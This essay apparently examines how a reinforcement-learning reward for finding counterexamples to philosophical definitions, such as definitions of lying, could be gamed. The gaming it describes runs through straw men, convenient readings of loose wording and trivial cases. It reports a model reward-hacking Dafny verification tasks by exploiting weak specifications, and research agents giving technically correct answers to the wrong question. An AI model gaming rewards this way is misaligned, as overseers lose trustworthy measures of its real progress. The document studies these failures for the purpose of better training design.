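# Gaming a Reward for Finding Counterexamples to Definitions and Principles

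## Definitions, counterexamples and a reward for finding them

Philosophers often ask questions such as "what is it to lie?" or "what is justice?". A traditional answer is a definition, which many philosophers call an analysis. A definition of lying gives conditions that every lie meets and nothing else meets. Other philosophers then look for a counterexample, a case that the definition classifies wrongly. If they find one, whoever holds the definition either gives it up or repairs it. This method is at least as old as Plato.

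Researchers could use reinforcement learning to make language models (the systems behind chatbots) better at philosophy. In this method, a trainer scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The trainer could give the model a definition or general principle and reward each counterexample it finds. But a model can earn this reward with cases that do little to change the definition or the view of the person who holds it. Nobody appears to have published an experiment with exactly this reward on philosophical definitions, so the evidence comes from related work on models that researchers graded without training them, on mathematics and program checking, and on models trained as critics.

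### Too broad and too narrow

A definition gives conditions that every case of a concept, and nothing else, is supposed to meet. A definition of lying is too broad if some case meets its conditions but isn't a lie, and too narrow if some lie doesn't meet them. To show either fault, a critic needs a verdict, a judgement about whether the case really falls under the concept, and that verdict has to come from somewhere other than the definition being tested.

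The *Oxford English Dictionary*'s definition of lying, making a false statement with the intention to deceive, is too narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) retells a story by Sartre in which the Fascists in the Spanish Civil War interrogate a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks that Gris is with his cousins, and to mislead the guards he says that Gris is in the cemetery. By bad luck, Gris is there. Ibbieta's statement was true, so he did not lie by the dictionary's definition, though he did by the one philosophers most widely accept.

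Plato's *Republic* contains the classic case of a definition that is too broad. After Cephalus praises wealth for letting a man die without debts to gods or men, Socrates asks whether justice is telling the truth and paying back what one has received. Suppose a friend lends you weapons while he is in his right mind, goes mad, and demands them back. If you return them, you pay back what you received, but you do not act justly. Cephalus agrees, and his heir Polemarchus offers a repair, a change to the definition that gets the awkward case right. He says that justice is rendering to each his due. But the weapons are still in one sense due to their owner, so Polemarchus has to add that friends owe friends good and no evil, which brings the meaning of "due" closer to "fitting".

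A principle is a general claim about what is true or what people ought to do, such as "return what you have borrowed". It is looser than a definition because it need not hold in both directions. Someone can accept this principle without thinking that acting well consists only of returning things. A principle may also allow exceptions. Someone who thinks that people should *generally* return what they borrow can accept the mad friend as an exception and keep the principle.

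The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) separates descriptive definitions, which aim to fit the way people already use a word, from stipulative ones, which assign a meaning regardless of existing usage. Counterexamples drawn from existing usage are objections only to descriptive definitions. Rudolf Carnap called a mixed kind explication, which respects the central uses of a term and stipulates the others. For example, set theorists define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}, which has the odd consequence that x is a member of a member of the pair. This isn't part of the ordinary notion of an ordered pair, but it is no objection to the definition, which does the job mathematicians want from it.

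The same entry distinguishes a definition with no *actual* counterexamples from one with no *possible* counterexamples. "George Washington is the first President of the United States" has no actual counterexamples, but it has possible ones, since someone else might have held the office first. Philosophers usually require at least that a definition have no possible counterexamples, so an invented case works as well as a real one. Socrates' example of a friend who goes mad doesn't depend on any friend of his having done so. Critics can therefore produce cases with little effort, which matters a good deal once they are rewarded for them.

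### The actor on stage

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models attack and repair definitions of twenty concepts. One of the definitions was "To lie is to say something when you don't believe it's true". It correctly counts Ibbieta as lying, since he didn't believe what he told the guards, but a single counterexample is enough to show that it is wrong.

An actor playing a queen tells the audience that her husband, the king, died two months ago. The actor doesn't believe this, since she has never been married, so by the definition she has lied. But she plainly hasn't, because she doesn't intend anyone watching to take the line as true. The definition is therefore too broad.

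The actor clearly isn't lying, but it is much less clear how to repair the definition. The traditional definition of lying adds a condition that the specimen lacks: a lie is a believed-false statement made to another person *with the intention that this person believe it*. The actor has no such intention, so by this definition she isn't lying. But many philosophers deny that lying requires an intention to deceive. Their standard case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is a sworn witness who gives untruthful testimony out of fear of the defendant, and who is lying even though he doesn't intend anyone in the courtroom to believe him. Some of these philosophers hold that the actor isn't lying for a different reason, which is that lying requires an assertion and an actor who delivers a line asserts nothing. A few hold that an untruthful statement is enough for a lie. Taken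 literally, that view seems to make the actor a liar, and most readers will probably count this against it.

### Why a reward for counterexamples is attractive

People want to train models on philosophy because they worry about where AI is heading. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues that AI systems will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them. In *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Forethought interviews Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written on decision theory and philosophical method. One topic they discuss is whether leading models' philosophical competence must lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

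One reason to expect a lag is that a trainer can run a program against tests and put a proof through a proof checker, but has nothing comparable for a theory of justice. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog says the biggest part of the challenge is that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) write in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that the broader family of tasks to which philosophy belongs lacks practical empirical feedback loops, but they built benchmarks to measure models on such tasks. One response is to first train a model to do the grading. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes fine-tuning a model to evaluate critiques of conceptual arguments, with the aim of later using such models to provide a reward. Most of the model's improvement was in telling low-quality critiques apart.

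Counterexamples seem to offer a way around the lack of an answer key. A definition makes a claim about all possible cases, so nobody can confirm it by checking every case, but a single case can refute it. People often have a firm opinion about that case without having any theory. For example, they can tell that an actor performing a role isn't lying without knowing how to define lying. So a marker who could never say which definition of lying is correct might still mark counterexamples to a bad one quite reliably. This is an advantage over asking a model for the right definition, which the marker would have no idea how to score.

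### The reward, written out

Call the exact claim under attack the target, T, and the person or model that holds it the defender. For a definition, let T(c) be 1 if the case c meets the conditions in T, and 0 if it doesn't. Let V(c) be 1 if c really falls under the concept, and 0 if it doesn't. V(c) is the correct verdict. Then:

- c is a counterexample to T if T(c) ≠ V(c).
- T is too broad at c if T(c) = 1 and V(c) = 0. The actor is a case of this.
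- T is too narrow at c if T(c) = 0 and V(c) = 1.

The trainer would like to use the reward R(T, c), which equals 1 if T(c) ≠ V(c) *and* the mismatch matters, and 0 otherwise. The second condition is there because a definition can be wrong about a very unusual case in a way that neither its defender nor anyone else has reason to care about.

Nobody can compute R, because there is no table of correct verdicts and deciding whether a mismatch matters takes judgement. The trainer instead uses a grader, which gives each submitted case a score, G(T, c). The grader can be a human reader, a program or another language model. Training raises G, and it raises R only to the extent that the two are correlated.

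Rewarding counterexamples is much easier when a program can check them, as in mathematics. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model receives a false conjecture and proposes an object meant to refute it, and a program checks whether the object satisfies the hypotheses and falsifies the conclusion. In one version of the reward, the share of hypotheses satisfied counts for up to 0.25, a false conclusion for 0.65, and correct formatting for 0.10, with deductions for giving up or for unreadable output. For the conjecture that every odd number greater than 1 is prime, the number 9 scores the full 1.0. The number 7 meets both hypotheses but is prime, so it scores 0.35. With these weights, such a near miss can never outscore an answer that falsifies the conclusion.

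Even this formula only approximates what the trainer wants. As printed, it gives the number 4 a score of 0.125 + 0.65 + 0.10 = 0.875, although 4 is not odd and so has no bearing on the conjecture. This is easy to fix in mathematics, because the program has already worked out which hypotheses fail, but in the actor's case no program computes V(c).

### When the checker works and the reward still fails

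Reward hacking is earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. It can happen even when the grader makes no mistake, though people tend to picture it as fooling the grader.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small open model to write programs in Dafny. A Dafny program comes with a formal specification of what it must achieve, and an automatic verifier tries to prove that the program meets it. A program earned 1 if it compiled and verified without tampering with the specification, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. The average score on 265 problems held out from training rose from 0.022 to a best of 0.581, which looks like a model learning to write verified software.

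Tan then read what the model had written for five of those problems over the course of training. One problem asked for the remaining area of a farm. The specification required the result to equal RemainingFarmArea(a, b), and the problem text included that function, with its formula ab − a − b + 1. The model's program did nothing but call the function, and it earned full reward. Another problem, about packing cowbells, required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned zero.

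The verifier was right to accept both programs, because both satisfy their specifications. The specifications required less than their authors wanted, and Tan concludes that the reward optimised exactly the formal objective it was given. How much of the climb to 0.581 came from such tricks is unknown, since five problems are enough to show that a trick exists but not how common it is. Tan filtered out unfaithful, leaky and trivial problems and trained again, and the best held-out score was 0.247. That drop doesn't show how much the tricks had contributed, because the second set drew on more sources than the first and the filter also removed easy problems.

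Suppose a grader could judge perfectly whether T(c) ≠ V(c) but checked nothing else. A model could earn full marks with an endless supply of correct counterexamples that wouldn't matter to any defender, much as the Dafny model earned full marks with a correct program that solved nothing. A submission games the reward if it can earn it without showing the defender wrong in a way that matters. Some of these submissions contain a false verdict that the grader accepts, and others are entirely accurate.

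### Five things a grader can get wrong

To score a case properly, a grader has to settle five questions, and the cheap tactics enter at these points.

1. Which claim does the case attack? The target has to be what the defender holds. Cephalus had only praised wealth for keeping a man honest and out of debt. Socrates turned the remark into a definition of justice and then refuted the definition.
2. On which reading? A reading is one admissible way of making a loose wording precise. "Say" can mean "utter" or "assert". The actor utters her line and doesn't assert it, so she refutes the definition of lying only on the wider reading.
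3. Is it a definite case? The description has to be coherent, and it has to settle whatever the verdict depends on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an actor who delivers a line about his life being too short so that the audience will believe he is really dying. On the traditional definition he lies. A story about an actor that leaves out what she intends the audience to believe could be about either of them.
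4. Is the verdict right? John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, and doesn't mention that she went out with him last night. If that is a lie, the specimen definition is too narrow, because Mary believes what she says. The traditional definition makes it misleading and no lie. Some philosophers count any statement made with the intention to deceive as a lie. A grader that accepts or rejects the case has taken a side.
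5. Does it matter? The actor forces a new condition into the definition, and philosophers still disagree about which condition it should be. Other cases are just as correct, and the defender can deal with them by changing a word, or by saying "fine, except then" and carrying on as before.

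## Refuting a claim the defender does not hold

A man on a railway platform tells a stranger that the next train leaves at ten past four. He read the time off an outdated timetable, and the train has already gone. His statement was false, but he didn't lie.

A model asked for a counterexample to the definition "To lie is to say something when you don't believe it's true" might submit a man who says something false that he believes. The submission fails because the definition correctly counts him as not lying. He is a counterexample to a different definition, "To lie is to say something false". If a grader accepts him anyway, the model is rewarded for refuting a claim that the defender doesn't hold.

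Argumentation theorists call this move a straw man. Oswald and Lewiński (2014), in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, describe it as misrepresenting someone's position in order to refute it easily. In the notation of the reward, let T be the claim the defender holds and T′ a claim that resembles it. A case c, submitted as a counterexample to T, is a straw man if:

- T′(c) ≠ V(c), so c really is a counterexample to T′;
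- T(c) = V(c), so c is no counterexample to T.

For the man on the platform, T′(c) = 1, V(c) = 0 and T(c) = 0.

The condition on T matters because some misquotations do no harm. Skeptic Ink's *the use and misuse of straw men in argumentation* (2014) describes a biologist who argues from geological features against a creationist's view that the Earth is 4,000 years old. The creationist actually thinks it is about 6,000 years old, but he can't complain of a straw man, since the evidence counts against both figures. Similarly, a critic might misquote the definition of lying as "To lie is to say something you believe is false" and then submit the actor playing the queen, a counterexample that refutes both the misquotation and the real definition.

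When a definition is one sentence long, a grader can see that the case of the man on the platform fails by checking it against that sentence. This is harder when the target sits inside a long passage, or when the submission opens by restating the target and the grader checks the case against the restatement. The honest mistake is also a good objection to a familiar definition of lying. A judge model that has often met it as an objection may accept it without checking which definition is under attack, though this is a guess about how such models fail.

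### Misquoting, selecting and inventing

Suppose a definition of lying says "you don't believe it's true" and is misquoted as "you believe it isn't true." The wordings sound alike, but they differ when the speaker has no opinion. A used-car salesman tells a customer that a car has had one previous owner, though he has never looked at its papers and has no idea whether it has. The real definition counts him as lying, and the misquoted one doesn't. If he is lying, he is a counterexample only to the misquotation, and if he isn't, only to the real definition. A grader that confuses the two wordings will therefore score the example wrongly either way.

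Critics can also drop a qualifier. If a critic leaves the intention to deceive out of the traditional definition of lying, an actor who says false things on stage is a counterexample to what remains, but not to the full definition. Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, give an example from ordinary argument. Philo reports that many people want the American Philosophical Association to amend its system of job interviews. Sophia rejects the suggestion on the ground that it would be undesirable to abandon the system completely.

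*Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) identified a form of the straw man fallacy that requires no misquotation. A critic can misrepresent the state of a whole debate by choosing a relatively weak opponent to answer, as Ribeiro explains in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008). Aikin and Casey call this a weak man.

Suppose a trainer asks for a counterexample to the view that lying requires an intention to deceive, and lets the model choose a published version of that view. The model quotes the *Oxford English Dictionary* and submits the case of Pablo Ibbieta, whose deceitful statement happened to be true. The quotation is accurate, and the verdict that he lied is correct. But the case refutes only the dictionary's requirement that a lie be false, which the traditional definition doesn't contain. A check that compares the quotation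 with its source would pass this submission.

Aikin and Casey use a third name, the hollow man, for cases where a critic invents a silly position and attributes it to a vaguely described opponent, often with the words "some say". A model has little room to do this when the trainer supplies the target. But if the model picks its own targets, it can write "Some people think that every false statement is a lie" and refute them with the example of the man on the platform. Nobody can check that sentence against what those people believe, because the model hasn't named them.

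Aikin and Casey don't think any of these moves is always a fallacy. A music teacher who tells a student that he sounds like a tortured cat is exaggerating to help him hear the fault. Someone who answers the worst argument against gay marriage first may only be clearing it out of the way. For Aikin and Casey, the fallacy lies in using the distortion to close off an argument too early or to make an opponent look incompetent. A trainer who rewards a counterexample treats the target as refuted, whether or not anyone meant to close the discussion, so there is less room for such innocent uses.

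### Principles that allow exceptions

The easiest way to make a straw man of a principle is to quote it word for word but read it more strictly than its defender does. Most people would say that Ibbieta did nothing wrong when he lied to the guards, but whether his lie is a counterexample to "Lying is wrong" depends on what the defender meant. Immanuel Kant held that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. A justified lie would refute the claim Kant held, so the dispute with him is over whether the lie was justified. But few people who say that lying is wrong agree with Kant, and against the rest the example refutes a claim they do not hold.

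Some of them mean it as a generic, a general statement such as "Birds fly" that contains no "all", "most" or "some". Penguins don't make "Birds fly" false. The truth of a generic doesn't depend only on how many cases fit it, either. "Ducks lay eggs" is true and "Ducks are female" is false, although every duck that lays eggs is female. Linguists and philosophers still disagree about what makes a generic true. If "Lying is wrong" is a generic, the defender has made no commitment about any particular lie, so T(c) has no value and a grader has nothing to compare with V(c). A trainer who wants to use the sentence anyway may be tempted to rewrite it as "Every lie is wrong". Each justified lie then earns a reward for refuting a claim the defender never made.

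Others mean it as a ceteris paribus claim, from the Latin for "other things being equal". Economists say that when the price of bread rises, people buy less of it, ceteris paribus. If a bakery raises its prices the day before a hurricane and sells more bread, that does not refute the claim, because the hurricane also made people want more bread. A counterexample would be a case where the price rose, nothing else relevant changed, and people bought more bread.

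W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), built a moral theory around principles that can give way to one another. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way you come across an accident whose victims you could help. You should stop and help. Ross held that the promise still counts in favour of meeting your friend, but the victims' need outweighs it. This explains why you ought to make it up to your friend afterwards. Ross called the duty to keep the promise *prima facie*. Many philosophers now prefer *pro tanto*, "to that extent", because "prima facie" suggests something that only looks like a duty.

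"Lying is pro tanto wrong" means that the fact that something is a lie always counts against it. For a lie x, let W(x) be 1 if telling it was wrong on balance, and let A(x) be 1 if its being a lie counted against it at all. Then:

- "Every lie is wrong" requires W(x) = 1 for every lie.
- "Lying is pro tanto wrong" requires only A(x) = 1 for every lie.

If Ibbieta was justified in lying, W = 0 for his lie, which refutes "Every lie is wrong". It doesn't refute the pro tanto principle, because a defender of that principle can agree that he was justified because Gris's life outweighed whatever reason he had not to lie to the guards.

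The pro tanto principle isn't vague, though, and it allows no exceptions, so one lie with nothing at all against it would refute it. But a grader will find it much harder to judge whether a lie has nothing against it than whether it was wrong. Most people have a ready opinion about whether Ibbieta acted wrongly. Fewer have one about whether his lie had a drawback that Gris's life outweighed or, given who the guards were, no drawback at all. Counterexamples were attractive as a training signal because people can often judge a case without a theory, and that is less true here.

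Bluffing is a more promising case for the critic. In some card games, players announce which cards they are putting down, and the rules allow false announcements. A player who puts down two sevens and says "two queens" says something he doesn't believe, so he is lying by the specimen definition, but it is hard to find anything against what he did. If he is lying, the pro tanto principle is false. Its defender can reply that the player, like the actor, isn't really lying. The bluff is then a counterexample to the definition, and the principle survives. If there is indeed nothing against bluffing, a critic who submits the bluff against both targets is right about at least one of them, but can't claim the reward for both.

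### Hedges that exclude nothing

A defender can abuse this tolerance for exceptions. Someone who answers every awkward case with "other things weren't equal there" seems to believe only that lying is wrong except when it isn't, which no case could refute. A grader that always accepted this answer would never reward a counterexample to a hedged principle, however good.

Pekka Väyrynen, who defends hedged principles, replies in *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles* (2009) that a hedge can have definite content. On his account, something explains why acts of a given kind are wrong, and the legitimate exceptions are the acts to which that explanation doesn't apply. Suppose, for illustration, that lying is wrong because it abuses the listener's trust that the speaker is saying what he thinks. Then bluffing at cards is an exception because the players don't trust each other's announcements. Lying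 to a trusting friend to get out of a dull evening isn't an exception, so a defender can't use the hedge to excuse it. What Ibbieta tells his guards is harder to classify, because they act on it but have no claim on his honesty.

Väyrynen's reply works if the defender has some explanation in mind. But many people accept that lying is wrong without knowing why, and a defender who chooses the explanation after seeing the case can choose one that makes the case an exception. So the reply shows that a hedged principle needn't be empty, but a particular defender's still might be. One way to find out is to ask the defender, before any critic submits a case, to describe one that would refute the principle. The critic can then look for a case like it.

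### When the defender's own words were careless

Defenders don't always write what they mean. Suppose a defender writes "Lying is saying things that aren't true", and a critic answers with the counterexample of the man on the platform. The defender protests that she obviously meant things the speaker doesn't believe, and the critic replies that he quoted her exactly.

Testing a proposed counterexample against a better version of the defender's claim, even out of kindness, can also be a fallacy, according to Aikin and Casey, who call it the iron man. In their example, Lesley Stahl asked Eric Cantor, then a Republican leader in the House of Representatives, in a television interview how his party's opposition to tax rises fitted with Ronald Reagan having raised taxes. Cantor denied that Reagan had. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that taxes were lower overall after Reagan's years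 in office, and accused Stahl of dishonesty. The blogger's claim was easier to defend than Cantor's, but it made Stahl's accurate criticism look like an attack on a straw man.

A grader that always substituted the best version of a claim would sometimes judge critics' counterexamples against claims the defender did not make. If the trainer were also training a defender model, that model would have little incentive to write carefully. Aikin and Casey describe this problem in the classroom, where a teacher who improves every remark can encourage students to make more badly stated ones.

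It seems fairest to judge the critic by the evidence of the defender's meaning that was available when the critic wrote. If the defender says two paragraphs later that honest people can be mistaken without lying, a critic who ignores this has made a straw man, even though he quotes the defender exactly. If the defender's sentence comes with no such clarification, the critic has attacked the only claim he was given, like a mathematician who refutes a conjecture as printed, and he should get credit.

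The defender's own testimony is a poor substitute for that evidence. A defender under attack can always say she meant something else. Stevens (2021) also points out in *Fooling the Victim* that a straw man can fool the person it misrepresents. Cephalus may be an example, since he accepted Socrates' refutation of a definition he had never offered.

### Whether people notice

Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, write that the only way to detect a misrepresentation is to know the correct representation. A reader who has only the critic's version can't tell that it is distorted. Experiments that show people the original statement next to the distorted one therefore test detection under easy conditions.

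Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019), in *What makes a straw man acceptable?*, ran three such experiments to find out which wordings make readers more likely to accept a straw man. Readers accepted a straw man more readily when it distorted the speaker's supporting argument than when it distorted the position itself. They were warier when the French word *puisque*, roughly "since", marked the distorted content as the other person's view. They were also more accepting when the straw man stayed close to what the speaker had explicitly said. In one item, a speaker says that having a child means a lot of financial charges. Changing this to "financial ruin" is the kind of distortion readers accepted more readily, while "it's only about the money" is the kind they accepted less readily.

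In *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?*, Schumann (2022) had 75 French speakers, in groups of 37 and 38, read forty short dialogues. In each dialogue, Barbara makes a proposal and gives a reason, and Alexandre responds with either a fair restatement of the reason or a distorted one (a straw man). One group rated how far Alexandre agreed with Barbara, on a scale from 1 to 6. The other rated how far he disagreed, and Schumann reversed those scores to combine the two sets. Perceived agreement with Barbara's reason averaged 4.65 after a fair restatement and 4.04 after a straw man. Perceived agreement with her proposal averaged 4.65 and 4.42, respectively.

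Schumann concludes that people aren't easily fooled. The differences are statistically reliable, but 4.04 is still on the "agrees" side of the scale. Her participants also judged whether Alexandre agreed with Barbara, not whether he had reported her correctly. Someone could notice the disagreement and still believe that he had given her reason accurately. The earlier results are more worrying for a grader of counterexamples. If human graders share these habits, training would favour straw men that keep nearly all of the defender's words, such as a principle quoted without its "generally", over obvious caricatures.

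### Whether models notice

Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, say that detecting fallacies accurately is a significant challenge for language models. Their method adds counterarguments, explanations and the arguer's likely goals to the text before the model classifies it. They tested it on 29 types of fallacy with models from the GPT and LLaMA families. Without further training, the method raised the F1 score by as much as 0.60. F1 combines the share of fallacies a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. It runs from 0 to 1, so where the gain was that large, the earlier method can't have scored above 0.40.

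*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether fallacies persuade models. Its benchmark, LoFa, is built from 1,952 factual questions and 19,492 fallacious arguments of ten kinds, each for a wrong answer. A model goes on to the fallacies only if it answers the question correctly and keeps its answer when given the false claim without an argument. It then sees up to three arguments that use the same kind of fallacy, and the experimenters ask the question again after each one. The resistance score is the percentage of cases in which the model hasn't switched to a wrong answer after all three.

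| Model | Resistance to straw men (%) | Average over ten fallacies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.6 | 59.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.4 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.0 | 77.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.5 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4 | 78.1 | 84.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.5 | 89.5 |

Every model was worse at resisting straw men than at resisting the ten fallacies on average. When Shen and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to reason step by step before answering one of the four question sets, its resistance to straw men improved by about 13%, the largest gain for any of the ten fallacies.

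All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger, so the absolute numbers are probably out of date. Some of the arguments labeled "straw man" also fit that label only loosely. For example, one question asks for the most abundant element in the Earth's crust, which is oxygen. The first argument is a real straw man because it attacks people who point to the oxygen in air and water, when the question was about solid rock. The second accepts that oxygen makes up 46% of the crust by weight but objects that weight is a misleading measure, which doesn't misrepresent anyone's position.

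LoFa also tests a different task from grading counterexamples. Its models had to stick to a fact they had already learned, whereas a judge model has to compare a critic's version of a claim with the defender's. The judge's task is easier in that it can be given both texts, but harder in that it has no known answer to rely on. Shen and colleagues also produced their arguments without feedback from the models they tested. A critic model in training would get feedback from its judge with every reward, and could adjust its straw men to whatever the judge had accepted.

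## Refuting one reading of a loose wording

A critic can quote a definition exactly and still refute something its defender didn't mean, because most sentences allow more than one meaning. Suppose a job applicant forges a reference from her last employer, writing that she never missed a day's work when she missed dozens. She has lied to the new employer without speaking.

A model could submit the forger as a counterexample to "To lie is to say something when you don't believe it's true". If "say" means "speak aloud", the model is right that the definition is too narrow, because it doesn't count her as lying. But people also use "say" for writing, as in "What did she say in her letter?", and on that reading the definition correctly counts her as lying.

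The forged letter refutes something the defender's sentence can mean, so it isn't a straw man unless she has already mentioned that writing counts. If she hasn't, a grader has to decide how free she is to choose a meaning after seeing the case.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and omission

A wording is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings. "Say" can mean "speak aloud" or "put into words", and the actor's case depended on whether the word means "utter" or "assert".

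A wording is vague if its meaning has no exact boundary, as with "believe". Suppose a clerk who thinks a parcel is about 60% likely to arrive on Friday tells a customer that it will. If believing something only takes thinking it more likely than not, she believes what she said, and the definition doesn't count her as lying. If it takes near certainty, she doesn't believe it, and the definition does count her as lying. Most people would call her careless at worst, so a critic has a counterexample only by taking "believe" to require near certainty.

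Writers also leave out conditions that seem too obvious to mention. A man alone in front of a mirror practises telling his boss that he has another job offer. He has no offer, so he says something he doesn't believe, but he isn't lying. The definition doesn't include a listener, whereas the traditional definition requires a statement made to another person.

The man at the mirror gives a critic a better claim than the forger does, because the forger is a counterexample only in the less likely sense of "say". The man at the mirror refutes the sentence in its ordinary sense, so the defender has to add words to answer the case. She could have meant those words all along, or they could be a repair. One way to tell is to ask people who haven't seen the case to spell out the definition in full. Most would probably assume a listener, but probably fewer would think to exclude plays until somebody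 mentioned the actor playing the queen.

### Two miles and a carton of milk

The next two cases come from Drucker and Mahowald, who had five people and a judge model rate counterexamples produced by a model. One definition of "neighbour" required close proximity, and the counterexample was a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. The human raters and the judge model all rejected it, because closeness is relative and two miles can well count as close.

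People don't use "close" to mean a fixed distance. A close star is further away than a distant village, and a house two miles away is close where the other houses are ten miles away. The critic's objection that the definition is too narrow works only if "close" does mean a fixed distance, say a few hundred yards, so that the definition excludes the family down the road, who are neighbours.

"Neighbour" is vague too, and its meaning seems to vary with context in the same way as that of "close". Someone who lives two miles away is hardly a neighbour in the middle of a city but may well be one on a prairie. If the two words vary together, the definition's vagueness is not a fault, since a sharper definition would fit "neighbour" less well. To refute the definition, a critic needs a case where one word applies and the other doesn't.

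The other case split the raters. The definition was that to accuse is "to say someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother who tells her child "You left the milk out again." Drucker and Mahowald report that three of the five people accepted it. One rejected it because he or she thought that the mother was accusing the child and that the definition covered this. The remaining rater said the definition was ambiguous between two claims:

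- The accuser says that someone did a certain thing, and that thing is in fact wrong.
- The accuser says that someone did a certain thing and also says that it was wrong.

Suppose that leaving the milk out is a small wrong. The mother says that the child did it. Her "again" suggests that she thinks it was wrong, but she doesn't say so. Her remark is an accusation if the definition requires only that she say the child did something that is in fact wrong. It isn't one if she must also say that the act was wrong. The case therefore refutes exactly one of these readings, whichever verdict on the mother is right. If she is accusing the child, the second reading fails, and if she is only grumbling, the first does.

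So two raters can both mark the case "valid" for opposite reasons, one because they think the definition is too narrow and the other because they think it is too broad. A grader that records only "valid" will count this as agreement.

### A test for outright refutation

In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), the philosopher Kit Fine developed supervaluationism, an account of vague language. There are many ways to make a vague sentence precise, but some are inadmissible. For example, nobody may draw the line for "close" so that a house three miles away is close and a house two miles away in the same valley isn't. On this account, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making it precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

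This suggests a test for counterexamples. Let r be an admissible reading of the target T, and let T_r(c) be 1 if the case c meets T's conditions on that reading and 0 otherwise. Then c refutes T outright if T_r(c) ≠ V(c) for every r.

The forger fails this test, because she is no counterexample once "say" covers writing. The clerk and the family two miles away fail it too. Mary, who misled John about Valentino by telling him something true, might pass. She believes what she says, so the definition doesn't count her as lying on any reading of "say" or any threshold for "believe". If she is lying, the definition is too narrow. But philosophers disagree about whether she is, so a critic who uses her case avoids a dispute about wording but still has to defend the claim that she is lying.

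The actor is a weaker counterexample than she first seemed. The table below applies three readings of "say" to three cases, and "right" means that the definition classifies the case correctly. The new case is a novelist who opens a story with "I was born in Lisbon in 1921" and isn't lying, although she was born somewhere else.

| Reading of "say" | Forged reference (a lie) | Novelist (not a lie) | Actor (not a lie) |
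|---|---|---|---|
| Speak aloud | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Put into words, spoken or written | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Assert, in speech or writing | Right | Right | Right |

The last row assumes that the forger asserts what she writes in her employer's name. If she doesn't, her case is a counterexample to the "assert" reading as well. Otherwise, the definition holds in all three cases, provided that "assert" is an admissible reading. The actor refutes the definition outright only if that reading is inadmissible.

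### When no single case is enough

Suppose the defender agrees that she didn't mean "assert", and nobody has thought of the actor, so the critic has only the forger and the novelist. The forger refutes the definition if "say" means "speak aloud", and the novelist refutes it if "say" means "put into words". Together they show that the definition is wrong on either reading. But neither case refutes it on both readings, so a grader that applied the test to one case at a time would reject both.

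The difference lies in the order of the quantifiers:

- One case refutes T outright if there is a c such that, for every r, T_r(c) ≠ V(c).
- A set of cases refutes T outright if, for every r, there is a c in the set such that T_r(c) ≠ V(c).

The former condition implies the latter, but not vice versa. Heaps of sand show the same pattern. Wherever we draw the line between heaps and non-heaps, some number of grains is the smallest that makes a heap, but no single number is the smallest wherever we draw it. Supervaluationists accept that "some number is the smallest" is true, even though "n is the smallest" isn't true for any particular n.

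A critic could use this against the definition of accusing. A witness tells the police that a man drove home at nine, and she doesn't know that he was drunk. She has said that he did something that was in fact wrong, but she hasn't accused him of anything. A shopkeeper tells his assistant, "You took the money from the till." He has accused her, though he hasn't said that taking it was wrong. The witness's case refutes the definition if it doesn't require the accuser to call the act wrong, and the shopkeeper's case refutes it if it does, so the defender can't save the definition by choosing a reading. A trainer who wants to reward this should let a critic submit several cases together and have the critic label each one with the reading it is meant to refute.

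The test also favors defenders who write loosely, because a sentence with more readings is harder to refute on all of them. The trainer can limit this by fixing the list of readings before any critic submits a case. To make the list, the trainer can ask either the defender or other people what they take the sentence to mean.

No grader can guarantee that such a list includes every reading. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), which is about translating mathematics into a language that a computer can check, argues that no AI system can determine in general whether a statement is ambiguous. The argument draws on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method of deciding whether an equation has whole-number solutions. The result concerns the worst case, though, and listing the ordinary senses of "say" isn't hard.

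### A correct answer to a different question

Mathematicians write more carefully than almost anyone, and they can often settle beyond reasonable doubt whether an argument is correct. Their experience with AI systems therefore gives some idea of how much trouble loose wording causes when people agree on the verdict.

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind a great many unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists over a thousand of them. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a research agent on the 700 problems that the site still marked as open. The agent, called Aletheia, was built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model. Its own checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians then went through them and set 12 aside as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended. They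 sorted the other 200 as follows:

| Judgement | Answers | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and an answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

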